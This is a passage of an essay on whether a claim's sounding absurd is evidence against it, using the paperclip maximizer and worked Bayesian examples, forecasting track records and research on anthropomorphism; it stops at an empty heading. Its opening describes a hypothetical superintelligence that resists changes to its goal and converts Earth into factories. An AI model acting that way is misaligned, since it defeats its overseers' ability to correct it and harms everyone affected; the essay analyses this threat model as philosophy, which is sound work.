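# Whether intuitive implausibility is evidence against claims about non-human optimizing agents

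## The objection "that's absurd" and the terms needed to judge it

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial agent, far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to think about what a very capable machine might do if its goals included nothing that people care about. A common response is that the idea is absurd, and that an argument involving a paperclip maximizer need not be taken seriously. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies evidence and justified belief, can address whether this response gives any reason to think such claims are false. The same question arises for any claim about an agent very unlike a person, though the best-known examples now come from artificial intelligence.

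The paperclip example dates from around 2003. According to *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, it came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who brought it up on a mailing list. Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to warn readers against expecting human motives in a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought it "perfectly possible" that such an intellect could have one wholly arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he described how this might happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into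 paperclip factories.

Many people have heard this argument and remain unconvinced. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, the writer Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls spending some months a decade earlier among people who feared such outcomes. He calls the paperclip story "deliberately absurd" and says he did not believe it then and does not believe it now. He also has other grounds, chiefly that talk of apocalypse feeds the hype on which AI companies raise money. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the wider idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He also gave a reason, telling the BBC that the fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines (Digital Trends, *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*).

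Anyone can examine those reasons as arguments. But many people infer that a claim is probably false simply because it strikes them as too odd to be true. Judging that inference requires care with words, because "absurd" and "intuition" each have several meanings and "agent" tends to bring a human being to mind.

### Optimizing processes, agents and final goals

The broadest term needed is *optimizing process*, which serves here as a working term for anything that selects outcomes by a criterion, whether or not it has a mind. *Defining optimization*, from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, notes that nobody has yet produced an accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* proposes a definition that treats the optimizer and what it works on as parts of a single physical system.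 Flint wanted a concept wide enough to cover both a computer program solving an optimization problem and a team of people building a house.

An *agent* is an optimizing process that chooses actions using a model of the world. Dovetail also treats agents as a special kind of optimization process, and contrasts them with a ball rolling into a valley. The ball reliably ends up low, but without considering where the valley is. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

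Natural selection is an optimizing process but not an agent. Heritable traits that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations selection by this criterion, reproductive success, has large effects. But nothing in the process represents the criterion or looks ahead to the next generation. Natural selection therefore has no final goal in the sense used here, and sentences about what evolution "wants" are shorthand.

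A typical chess program looks ahead. It works through positions that its moves and the opponent's replies could lead to, scores them, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Its representation of the board is a model of a very small world, which is enough to make it an agent, though a narrow one. Its final goal is to win, and taking the opponent's queen is only a means to that goal, so it will give up its own queen to force mate. Bostrom did not count Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a superintelligence because it was smart in only one domain.

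Some readers will object to saying that a chess program has a goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to argue about whether Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, "wants" to win, and leave readers to define the word. A critic replies in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* that the question is more than verbal, because whether an AI system is conscious and really wants things affects what we should predict it will do. The definition of an agent given above requires only a model and choices that depend on the model, so it leaves open whether an agent is conscious. If the critic is right, that would be a substantive reason to doubt some forecasts about artificial agents, and a better reason than that they sound strange.

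A person has a far wider model of the world than a chess program and much less tidy goals. People work for money and want the money for something else, and if one keeps asking what for, the answers tend to branch. Bostrom describes human motivation as competing drives, plans and ideals that shift with a person's state, and he doubts that people always have a single top goal. The paperclip maximizer has one simple goal, like the chess program, but understands the world at large at least as well as a person does. Nobody has met anything with both features to that degree, which is probably a good part of why the description sounds wrong.

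The idea of an intelligent agent devoted to making paperclips may also sound wrong because people use "intelligent" as praise, and such a life doesn't seem to deserve it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the word more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Some critics argue against the thesis on other grounds, but a person who says "something that clever would never do something that stupid" may be commenting on the word "clever" rather than on what the agent would do.

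### Which claim sounds absurd

Someone who calls the paperclip maximizer absurd could be rejecting the claim that such an agent is possible, that somebody will build one, on purpose or by mistake, or that it would consume the Earth if it existed. A person can consistently accept the first and third claims while finding the second ridiculous, and many who use the example hold roughly that view. *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place, explains that the example uses paperclips partly because nobody is likely to implement that goal and partly because it carries little emotional weight. Bostrom's 2012 paper offers equally odd goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi forever.

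Some of the oddness is deliberate. The inventors of the paperclip maximizer wanted a goal that no listener would mistake for a worthy one, so a listener who remarks on how unworthy it is has understood the illustration. O'Connell ends his column by comparing present-day techno-capitalism to a paperclip maximizer that treats human lives as raw material for profit, and he finds some "poetic truth" in this. He means it as a metaphor, and the actors in it are companies rather than a rogue machine. The story is still about one goal pursued without limit at everyone's expense, but with profit in place of paperclips it no longer strikes him as silly. Anyone weighing an impression of absurdity has to ask which part of the claim produces it.

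### Intuitions and impressions of absurdity

From here on, an *intuition* is a judgement that something is or is not so, reached without conscious inference. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) reviews the main candidates. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. Others limit them to beliefs not consciously inferred from other beliefs, and a third group holds that an intuition is a state of mind, distinct from belief, in which something *seems* true.

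The working definition is closest to the middle view, which faces the well-known difficulty that an intuition can persist after a person has rejected it. Similarly, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A reader may find no fault in Bostrom's reasoning, accept its conclusion and still feel that the paperclip maximizer is ridiculous. "Judgement" must therefore include verdicts that occur to a person, even ones the person goes on to overrule.

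The encyclopedia entry also excludes expert judgements of the kind made by experienced nurses and fire-fighters, who can tell at once that an infant has an infection or which way a fire will go, without being able to explain how. It leaves these out because its subject is the kind of intuition that philosophers rely on, for instance that a square cannot have five sides. A forecast about what a machine would do seems closer to the fire-fighter's judgement than to the one about squares, because it concerns how something in the world behaves and events could show it to be wrong.

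An *impression of absurdity* is the intuition that a claim is too odd to be true. It differs from the reasoned conclusion that the claim is false, though people often express both in the same words.

### Three meanings of "absurd"

When someone says "that's absurd", the remark may report that the claim does not fit familiar patterns. Machines do not usually have ambitions, clever people do not usually devote themselves to stationery, and the world does not usually end because of a factory. The listener compares the claim with what such things are normally like and feels the mismatch at once, with no calculation. (The habit of treating the mismatch as a sign of falsehood has its own name, the absurdity heuristic.)

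"That's absurd" can also mean that the speaker gives the claim a very low probability, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million, without stating the number. That probability is a conclusion, and a listener can fairly ask what it is based on. If it is based on a long study of how engineers build AI systems, that study is the evidence. If it is based only on the claim sounding strange, the low probability is not further evidence, and a speaker who offers both is counting the same consideration twice.

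In its strictest sense, "absurd" means that a claim contradicts a principle that many other claims depend on. The purest cases come from mathematics. Nicholas Rescher's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives division by zero as an example. Suppose some nonzero number *x* could be divided by zero to give a definite quantity *Q*. Then *x* would equal 0 × *Q*, which is 0, and that contradicts the supposition that *x* is not zero. Allowing the division would mean giving up a great deal of arithmetic. Outside mathematics, the principle may be a law of nature, as when a physicist dismisses a perpetual motion machine because it would violate the conservation of energy.

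Rescher notes that people apply the label *reductio ad absurdum* to refutations of different strengths. The untenable consequence may be a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or merely an implausibility or anomaly, and he adds that logicians and mathematicians generally mean self-contradiction. A speaker can easily exploit this ambiguity, because "that leads to absurdity" sounds like a proof even when, as in many conversations, the speaker's only reason for saying it is that the consequence sounded peculiar.

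The paperclip maximizer could be absurd in the demanding sense for some people. Suppose a philosopher holds, as a basic principle, that any sufficiently intelligent being comes to see what is worth pursuing and is moved to pursue it. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer contradicts that principle. The philosopher then has an argument, and its strength depends on the principle and on whether the contradiction is real, not on how the conclusion sounds to a newcomer. Of the three meanings of "absurd", only the failure to fit familiar patterns is an impression whose worth as evidence is in doubt. A judgment that something is improbable needs grounds of its own, and a clash with a principle already supplies some.

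### Predicting and valuing

The impression also has to be kept apart from a reaction to how bad or pointless the imagined outcome would be. The essay *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* points out that some intuitions serve as predictors, so it makes sense to ask about their track record. A beginner's feeling that a chess position favours White is weak evidence, but a grandmaster's is strong, because the grandmaster has studied many positions and learned from wins and losses which feelings to trust. The oddness of quantum superposition is a weak argument against quantum mechanics, because medium-sized objects, not subatomic particles, shaped human intuitions about matter.

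Other intuitions express how compelling the person finds some value or norm. The essay's examples include the "repugnant conclusion", the claim in population ethics that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Someone who recoils from this is not making a forecast, so the essay calls it a category error to object that they have no experience of enormous populations and therefore lack the feedback that trains a chess player.

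Some philosophers may not accept that, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. Moral realists hold that there are facts about right and wrong, so on their view an intuition about value can be correct or mistaken. Much of the literature surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* concerns whether such intuitions can support moral beliefs. Even so, "reliable" means something different for predictions than for value judgements. We can check a prediction about what a machine will do against what machines then do. Defenders of a value judgement have no observed outcome to check it against in that way, so they appeal to considerations such as whether it fits a person's other considered judgements and survives further reflection.

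With the paperclip maximizer, it is easy to confuse the judgment that an outcome would be worthless with the prediction that it won't happen. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Liron Shapira asked a guest who welcomes rapid AI progress whether he saw much value in a universe tiled with tiny paperclips. The guest replied that of course he did not, "but that outcome will not happen." That answer kept the two separate, but his reason for the prediction was that such a goal would be boring. Boredom is a human response to a pursuit, and the two men disagreed partly about whether it would affect the agent in question. Nearly everyone, including those who worry most about AI, agrees that pursuing such a goal would be pointless, but the prediction that nothing that intelligent would do it needs separate support.

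### What remains to be settled

The impression at issue is a predictive one, the unreasoned sense that a claim about what some unfamiliar agent is or would do fits so badly with known things that it cannot be true. It is evidence against a claim only if people have it more readily about false claims of this kind than about true ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that difference, and a person who dismisses a claim on this basis alone needs the difference to be large. The impression might add nothing once that person knows in detail how a particular agent works, or discovers that the impression came from the comic sound of the word "paperclip".

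## When an impression of absurdity changes the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A claim with a 20% probability has odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

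The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence here is that the claim struck somebody as absurd.

Suppose a person gives a claim a 20% probability on other grounds, and that 90% of false claims of this kind seem absurd to them, compared with 30% of true ones. If this claim seems absurd, the likelihood ratio is 30/90, or one third, so the odds that it is true fall from 1:4 to 1:12, and the probability falls to about 8%. Equivalently, out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 6 of those seem absurd, while 80 are false and 72 of those seem absurd, so 6 of the 78 absurd-seeming claims are true.

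If 80% of the true claims sound absurd as well, the likelihood ratio becomes 8/9, and the probability falls only to about 18%. The feeling may be just as vivid as before, and it still arises for nine false claims in ten, but it is weaker evidence because it now arises for more of the true claims. People have trouble estimating how often true claims sound absurd, because a true claim tends to stop sounding absurd once everyone is used to it. To estimate this rate, people need a set of claims whose truth they have learned by other means. Some philosophers also want this kind of check for philosophical intuitions.

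If true and false claims seem absurd equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim's probability stays at 20%. A newcomer to quantum mechanics who finds every statement in the textbook ridiculous learns nothing from that reaction about which statements are true. Seeming absurd would count in a claim's favour only if true claims seemed absurd *more* often than false ones, which is a much stronger assumption than that the impression is uninformative. People who defend a strange idea by pointing out that great ideas sounded crazy at first need this stronger assumption.

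Most absurd-sounding claims can be false even when sounding absurd is only weak evidence against a claim. In the second example, 82% of the absurd-sounding claims are false, but so are 80% of all the claims.

An impression of absurdity justifies dismissing a claim outright only if it distinguishes true claims from false ones far better than it does in either example. Lowering a claim's probability from 20% to 0.1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/250. If 90% of false claims sound absurd, then fewer than one in 250 true claims can sound absurd.

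### When a calculation replaces the impression

A person who knows only how a claim sounds may have to rely on that impression. Better information can make the impression redundant. One piece of evidence *screens off* another when the second no longer changes the claim's probability once a person has the first.

*Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a helium balloon. Nearly all the objects people handle fall when released, so "this one will go up" sounds absurd, and for most objects that impression is right. But a party balloon that holds 14 litres displaces about 17 grams of air, and the helium inside it weighs a little over 2 grams, so it will rise unless the rubber and string weigh more than about 14 grams. Someone who has done this calculation should not then become less confident that the balloon will rise because rising objects seem odd. The impression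 was a rough guide to whether the object was heavier than the air it displaced, and it gives no further evidence once the object's weight and volume are known.

A calculation makes the impression of absurdity completely irrelevant only if the calculation is right. Suppose the person who gave a claim 20%, or 8% after allowing for the impression, now sees a calculation that would prove it. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the calculation contains an error that makes it worthless, and that the oddness of the claim has no bearing on whether the error is there. The claim then gets 54% with the impression and 60% without it. If the chance of error is one in a hundred, the impression makes a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. In practice, the oddness of a result is also a good reason to check the arithmetic again, and after that check it has little further effect on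 the odds.

Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something's probability by its resemblance to a typical case. A useful heuristic can still have exceptions, so he asks when they are predictable and gives three cases.

The balloon belongs to the first, in which someone knows the underlying laws but still judges by surface oddness. His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in a radio telephone company. De Forest had said it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years, and the prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

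In the second case the overriding information is abstract but not a law of nature. Yudkowsky's example is the finding, as he reads the studies, that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health at the margin. Anyone who rejects that finding only because medicine obviously cures people is letting a surface rule outrank the data. (A person could also reject it after finding fault with the studies, which would be no bias at all.)

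In the third case, people extend a surface rule over a period in which it doesn't hold. Unlike the earlier cases, this can happen even when nobody has better information. Yudkowsky thinks the future is usually absurd by present standards, since ordinary life looks so different after fifty years. He doesn't conclude that anything can happen, because as far as he knew, none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. One commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, the law needed one amendment in a century when the surface rules about travel, medicine and communication failed repeatedly.

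He also suspects that people react more strongly when an absurdity would ruin a plan or suggests a cheat. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street seems odd, but people react more sharply if he promises that the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in return for your wallet. If he is right, the impression of absurdity is partly a response to what the speaker stands to gain. De Forest was selling stock, which may have made his correct forecast sound more like a swindle. Suspicion of a salesman is reasonable, but an independent inspection of the apparatus can screen it off too.

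### Saying 1% and saying 50%

Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", and that people would have done better to say "I don't know". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question it gives each answer 50%.

Whether someone who cries "absurd" does worse than that depends on how one scores forecasts. The logarithmic rule is a common choice. It charges a forecaster for the probability that he gave to what actually happened, and the penalty in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Saying 50% costs exactly 1 bit whatever happens. Saying 1% costs only 0.0145 bits if the event fails to happen, but 6.64 bits if it does. If a share *q* of the events come true, the average penalty for always saying 1% is

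6.64*q* + 0.0145(1 − *q*)

which passes 1 bit when *q* reaches about 0.149. So a person who gives 1% to everything that sounds absurd does worse than one who always says 50% as soon as more than about 15% of those things happen. The lower the stated probability, the fewer surprises it takes.

| Probability given to every absurd-sounding claim | Share coming true above which always saying 50% scores better |
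|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| One in a million | 5% |

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out how lopsided these bets are. Suppose that 10% of the claims someone calls absurd turn out to be true. Over ten such claims, a forecaster who says 1% instead of 10% loses a factor of ten on the true one and gains a factor of 0.99/0.90 on each of the nine false ones, or about 2.4 altogether. That forecaster does worse than one who says 10% by a factor of about four, but still comfortably beats someone who always says 50%.

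Failing this test would not show that the impression is worthless. Suppose that 20% of absurd-sounding claims come true and 50% of the others do. The impression is then quite good evidence, but anyone who gives absurd-sounding claims a 1% probability will score worse than someone who ignores the impression. Yudkowsky's wording seemed to imply that surface implausibility is no evidence at all. Another commenter strongly doubted this, but agreed that implausibility alone could never justify a very low probability for a forecast about the distant future.

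For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports the same figure for events they called impossible or nearly impossible.

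That is at the threshold for 1%, but the comparison with 50% makes the experts look better than they should. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock typically asked them to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, so someone with no idea would have given each about one third. Against that baseline, the threshold for saying 1% drops to about 10%, and the experts exceeded it. An expert who gave no points to an outcome that then happened would face an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

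Tetlock and colleagues have since objected, in *Long range subjective probability*, that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. The experts had also thought about their subjects, so their judgments were not bare impressions of absurdity. The figures are evidence against dismissing a claim with near certainty, whatever the reason, but they don't measure how accurate bare impressions would be.

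### Scored records of old forecasts

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had chosen his cases after the fact. One wrote that things that sounded absurd a century ago and then happened are a highly self-selected sample. Another quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who granted that people had laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, but added that "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". A fair test needs predictions recorded in advance and selected without regard to how they turned out.

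The critic who complained about self-selection remembered a list from 1900 of which maybe half had come true. The best-known list of that kind is by the journalist John Elfreth Watkins Jr., who asked specialists what the next hundred years would bring in their own fields. He opened by warning that the prophecies "will seem strange, almost impossible" (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review's *1900 Prophet Pegged Some Things Right Today*). Mental Floss' *Fact Check* finds remarkable hits and noteworthy misses among them, and Language Log's *A language of condensed words expressing condensed ideas* rates the list above most projections in science fiction. The first item shows how hard the list is to score, because it correctly predicted strong population growth but got nearly everything else wrong. Watkins expected between 350 and 500 million people in America and its possessions, while the 2000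 census counted about 281 million in the United States, and he thought Nicaragua would ask to join the Union.

Famous lists may also be unrepresentative, since people may share them because of their successful predictions. A comment on *Futurism's Track Record* raises this problem and asks for a systematic choice of which predictions to study. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the forecasts in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, but Wells is remembered as a prophet, and "at least partly" is a generous standard.

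Broader collections give lower figures. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what followed and found that less than half had come true or were on the way. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts grade these forecasts on a five-point scale, and about 45% passed. The panel gave high marks to the pervasive business use of computers and low marks to human hibernation. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right.

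Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, taken from government, industry and research documents. Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing. This is some reason to think that forecasters can do better than "I don't know" even over long periods, although the study's sponsor chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour.

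Other scorers have found much lower accuracy. The software engineer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and put the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% correct, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. All three are below the 15% threshold, so a listener who gave every one of their predictions 1% would have beaten a listener who always said 50%. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrongly forecast that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to the human lifespan every year. Many people would rightly have called that absurd. But as Luu notes, they could also have plotted life expectancy and seen that its growth was not accelerating, which would have been a better reason to reject the forecast.

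Much of the gap between these results comes from the scoring. Luu gave Kurzweil 7% on a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of Kurzweil in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. His predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, while those for 2019 had almost three false predictions for every true one. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* discusses the complaint that Karnofsky reads these results too generously. Since scores for one man's record range from 7% to 86%, a hit rate alone can't show whether absurd-sounding forecasts come true more or less than 15% of the time.

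The likelihood ratio is less sensitive to a scorer's general strictness, because it depends on whether odd forecasts fail more often than ordinary ones within a single set marked by the same people. In a comparison of this kind in Wise's study, predictions of change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions that things would stay the same. If departing from the familiar were a strong sign of falsehood, the predictions of change should have done clearly worse.

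The fullest data come from *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), which Leech's consultancy, Arb Research, produced at Karnofsky's request. The Big 3 are the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose them because they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and none of their fiction, for predictions. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend behind it). Karnofsky counts 4 and 5 as difficult, which means above trend, oddly detailed or without precedent. His tables cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and dividing their figures gives a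 likelihood ratio for being difficult.

| Writer | All predictions, right / wrong | Difficult predictions, right / wrong | Likelihood ratio of "difficult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 10 / 11 | 1.1 |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 14 / 10 | 1.6 |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 1 / 16 | 0.13 |
| All three | 171 / 218 | 25 / 37 | 0.86 |

Together, the writers got 44% of all their predictions right and 40% of the difficult ones. The likelihood ratio of 0.86 would lower a claim's probability from 20% to about 18%, much like the weaker of the two invented examples. The writers differed widely, however. When Heinlein made a surprising prediction, the surprise was good evidence that he was wrong, and would have lowered the probability from 20% to about 3%. For Asimov and Clarke, it was no evidence against the claim. There were only 62 difficult predictions in all, and the ratios above 1 may well be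 due to chance. The results suggest that the impression's value as evidence depends heavily on who is making the claim and how.

Difficulty is also an imperfect proxy for absurdity. Arb's scorers had to guess, decades later, how far a prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, and hindsight interferes with such guesses. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) observes that a correctly predicted marvel looks inevitable afterwards. Leech often had the opposite reaction while scoring, smirking at a claim before realising that it had come true under a different name.

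A poll taken at the time would settle the matter, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that nobody asked informed people in 1967 how likely they thought each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations was, so we can't tell which would have seemed surprising. All these records lack such a poll. They also include only predictions that someone believed or at least thought worth printing, and omit the many absurd ideas that nobody defended, so their hit rates are probably too high as a guide to absurd claims in general. They may be a fairer guide to claims that people have defended at length, such as those about the paperclip maximizer.

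On this evidence, Yudkowsky's claim about maximum entropy is too strong if it means that surface oddness carries no information, but it is roughly right about people who are nearly certain a claim is false because it sounds odd. Kahn and Wiener were too confident in the other direction. Muehlhauser reads them as expecting 90 to 95% of their list to come true.

### Resemblance to science fiction

"That sounds like science fiction" is similar to "that's absurd", and it can have some force because of how people come to hear ideas. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, an essay that tries to turn several gut reactions against AI catastrophe into explicit arguments, points out that people hear some ideas because they are good and others because somebody put them in an entertaining story. People rarely hear bad ideas that never appeared in a story. So among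 the ideas a person has heard, the fictional ones will tend to be worse, even if fiction writers are no worse than anyone else at picking ideas.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 ideas, 10% are good and 10% appear in fiction, with no connection between the two. Then 10 ideas are both good and fictional, 90 are only good, 90 are only fictional, and 810 are neither. A listener hears of an idea only if it is good or fictional, which makes 190 ideas. Of these, 100 are good, so an idea the listener has heard of has a 53% chance of being good. If the listener then learns that the idea comes from fiction, the chance drops to 10%, because only 10 of the 100 fictional ideas are good.

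The drop to 10% only returns the idea to its base rate, since 10% of all ideas are good. Before learning about the story, the listener could assume that the idea had probably spread because it was good, but the story provides another explanation. One tenth of the good ideas the listener hears are fictional and all of the bad ones are, so the likelihood ratio is 1/10, and it applies to a starting point of 53%. Someone who starts at 10% because most ideas are bad, and then applies the same ratio because this one resembles a film, counts the selection effect twice and arrives at about 1%.

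The conclusion depends on the assumption that fictional and non-fictional ideas are equally good. A commenter on the essay argues that the conclusion should depend on fiction's record instead. He sees no reason to change one's mind if writers choose ideas because they look cool and looking cool has nothing to do with coming true. He is right about someone who starts from the base rate, but someone who had thought the idea more likely because it was in circulation would still have reason to change their mind. He adds that science fiction influences what engineers try to build, and that some of its inventions, such as tablet computers, proved practical while others, such as jetpacks, did not.

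Suppose fiction is a good guide, and 20% of fictional ideas are good, compared with 10% of ideas overall. The listener now hears of 180 ideas, 100 of them good, and learning that one comes from fiction still lowers its chance of being good from 56% to 20%. The listener is right to think less of the idea than before, even though it is twice as likely to be good as an average idea.

An idea's origin in fiction, like the feeling that it is absurd, matters less once someone has examined the idea itself. Commenters on the essay accept its heuristics for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, and one holds that technical arguments should then "(mostly)" screen them off. The author replies that this overestimates the arguments and underestimates the heuristics, and gives the Marxist case for the collapse of capitalism as an example of an argument that probably seemed strong at the time.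 How far technical arguments should screen off the heuristics therefore depends on how often such arguments turn out to be wrong even after careful checking.

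## How people predict minds unlike their own

People often predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. Psychologists call this *simulation*, because the predictor uses their own mind as a model of the other person's. Suppose a woman hears that a colleague has been waiting an hour in the snow for a delayed train. She pictures the platform, finds that she would want a hot drink, and concludes that he has probably gone to look for one. If someone then tells her that he took off his coat and lay down in the snow, the claim will seem absurd to her.

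She based all of this on her own wants, which responded to the imagined platform much as they would to a real one, rather than on facts about the colleague. The result felt to her like what anyone would naturally do there. The report about the coat felt absurd because it was so different from that. She probably didn't notice that she was judging it against her own reaction.

The method works on the colleague because the colleague and the person making the prediction have similar bodies and brains, with the same evolutionary history behind them. In the same way, a driver can learn how a car will corner by driving another of the same model, without knowing anything about suspension. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that people have little alternative to using their own brains as models of other people's, because nobody can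 predict another brain by working through the firing of its neurons.

People who imagine being an agent whose behavior has different causes from their own can picture its situation accurately but still react with human wants. Someone imagining being a paperclip maximizer can picture the factory, and may even think of good ways to get more steel. But the work soon seems tedious, and turning a city into wire seems horrifying. The description of the agent gave no reason to expect either feeling. The person has supplied both, so the agent appears to be acting against its own inclinations.

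How strongly an impression of absurdity counts against a claim about an agent depends on how often the judge's choices match the agent's. Suppose the agent has two options, and the judge finds it absurd that the agent would take the one the judge would refuse. If their choices match in 90% of cases, true claims about the agent's choice sound absurd 10% of the time and false ones 90%. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the impression would lower a claim's probability from 20% to under 3%. If their choices match half the time, the impression is no evidence either way, and if they match less often than that, it counts in the claim's favour, though the judge may feel equally sure in all three cases.

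Even other mammals can differ from humans enough to make their behavior hard to predict. A mother rat risks meeting predators whenever she leaves her burrow to drink. She reduces the need for these trips by licking her pups and swallowing their urine, which lets her recover water and minerals. A person imagining life in the burrow is unlikely to think of this solution, and might well find it ridiculous.

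Simulation can also make a doubtful claim seem natural. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky suggests that the artist never asked what a giant insect would find attractive, and treated sex appeal as a property of the woman herself. The supplement adds that the picture would have felt absurd if the alien had desired a pine tree or a bag of pasta. But an insect from another planet has no obvious reason to prefer the woman. The covers are weak evidence of what the artists believed, because they were made to sell magazines to human buyers. They suggest, though, that many of those buyers did not find the alien's motive odd.

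### When people see human minds in things

People readily see human-like characters in things that have no minds. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film in almost purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, so the students were partly recovering a story that the psychologists had put there. But the students saw characters even though they knew they were looking at shapes.

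Anthropomorphism is the habit of expecting human traits in something that is not human. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why it is stronger at some times than at others. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they start from that knowledge and correct it if they have better information. The second is the wish to understand and predict whatever they are dealing with, and the third is the wish for company.

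Later experiments gave the theory some support. Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people were more inclined to attribute minds to gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper, though this was only a correlation. Waytz and colleagues found that people also attributed minds more readily to gadgets described as unpredictable. If the theory is right, people judging a strange and opaque artificial agent will tend to fall back on what they know about themselves, although that knowledge is least likely to fit such an agent. Their judgments may also depend on how lonely they are, which has no bearing on what the agent will do.

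Technical training may not prevent anthropomorphism. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes it as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced expertise. Ibrahim and Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms were common, and becoming more so, in work on large language models. A researcher who writes that a model "thinks" may only be using shorthand, but Ibrahim and Cheng also identify assumptions that affect what researchers do, such as that a model must reason in natural language or that tests written for people are the right way to evaluate it. They say these assumptions are often useful but can keep researchers from trying alternatives.

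### A scale set by human differences

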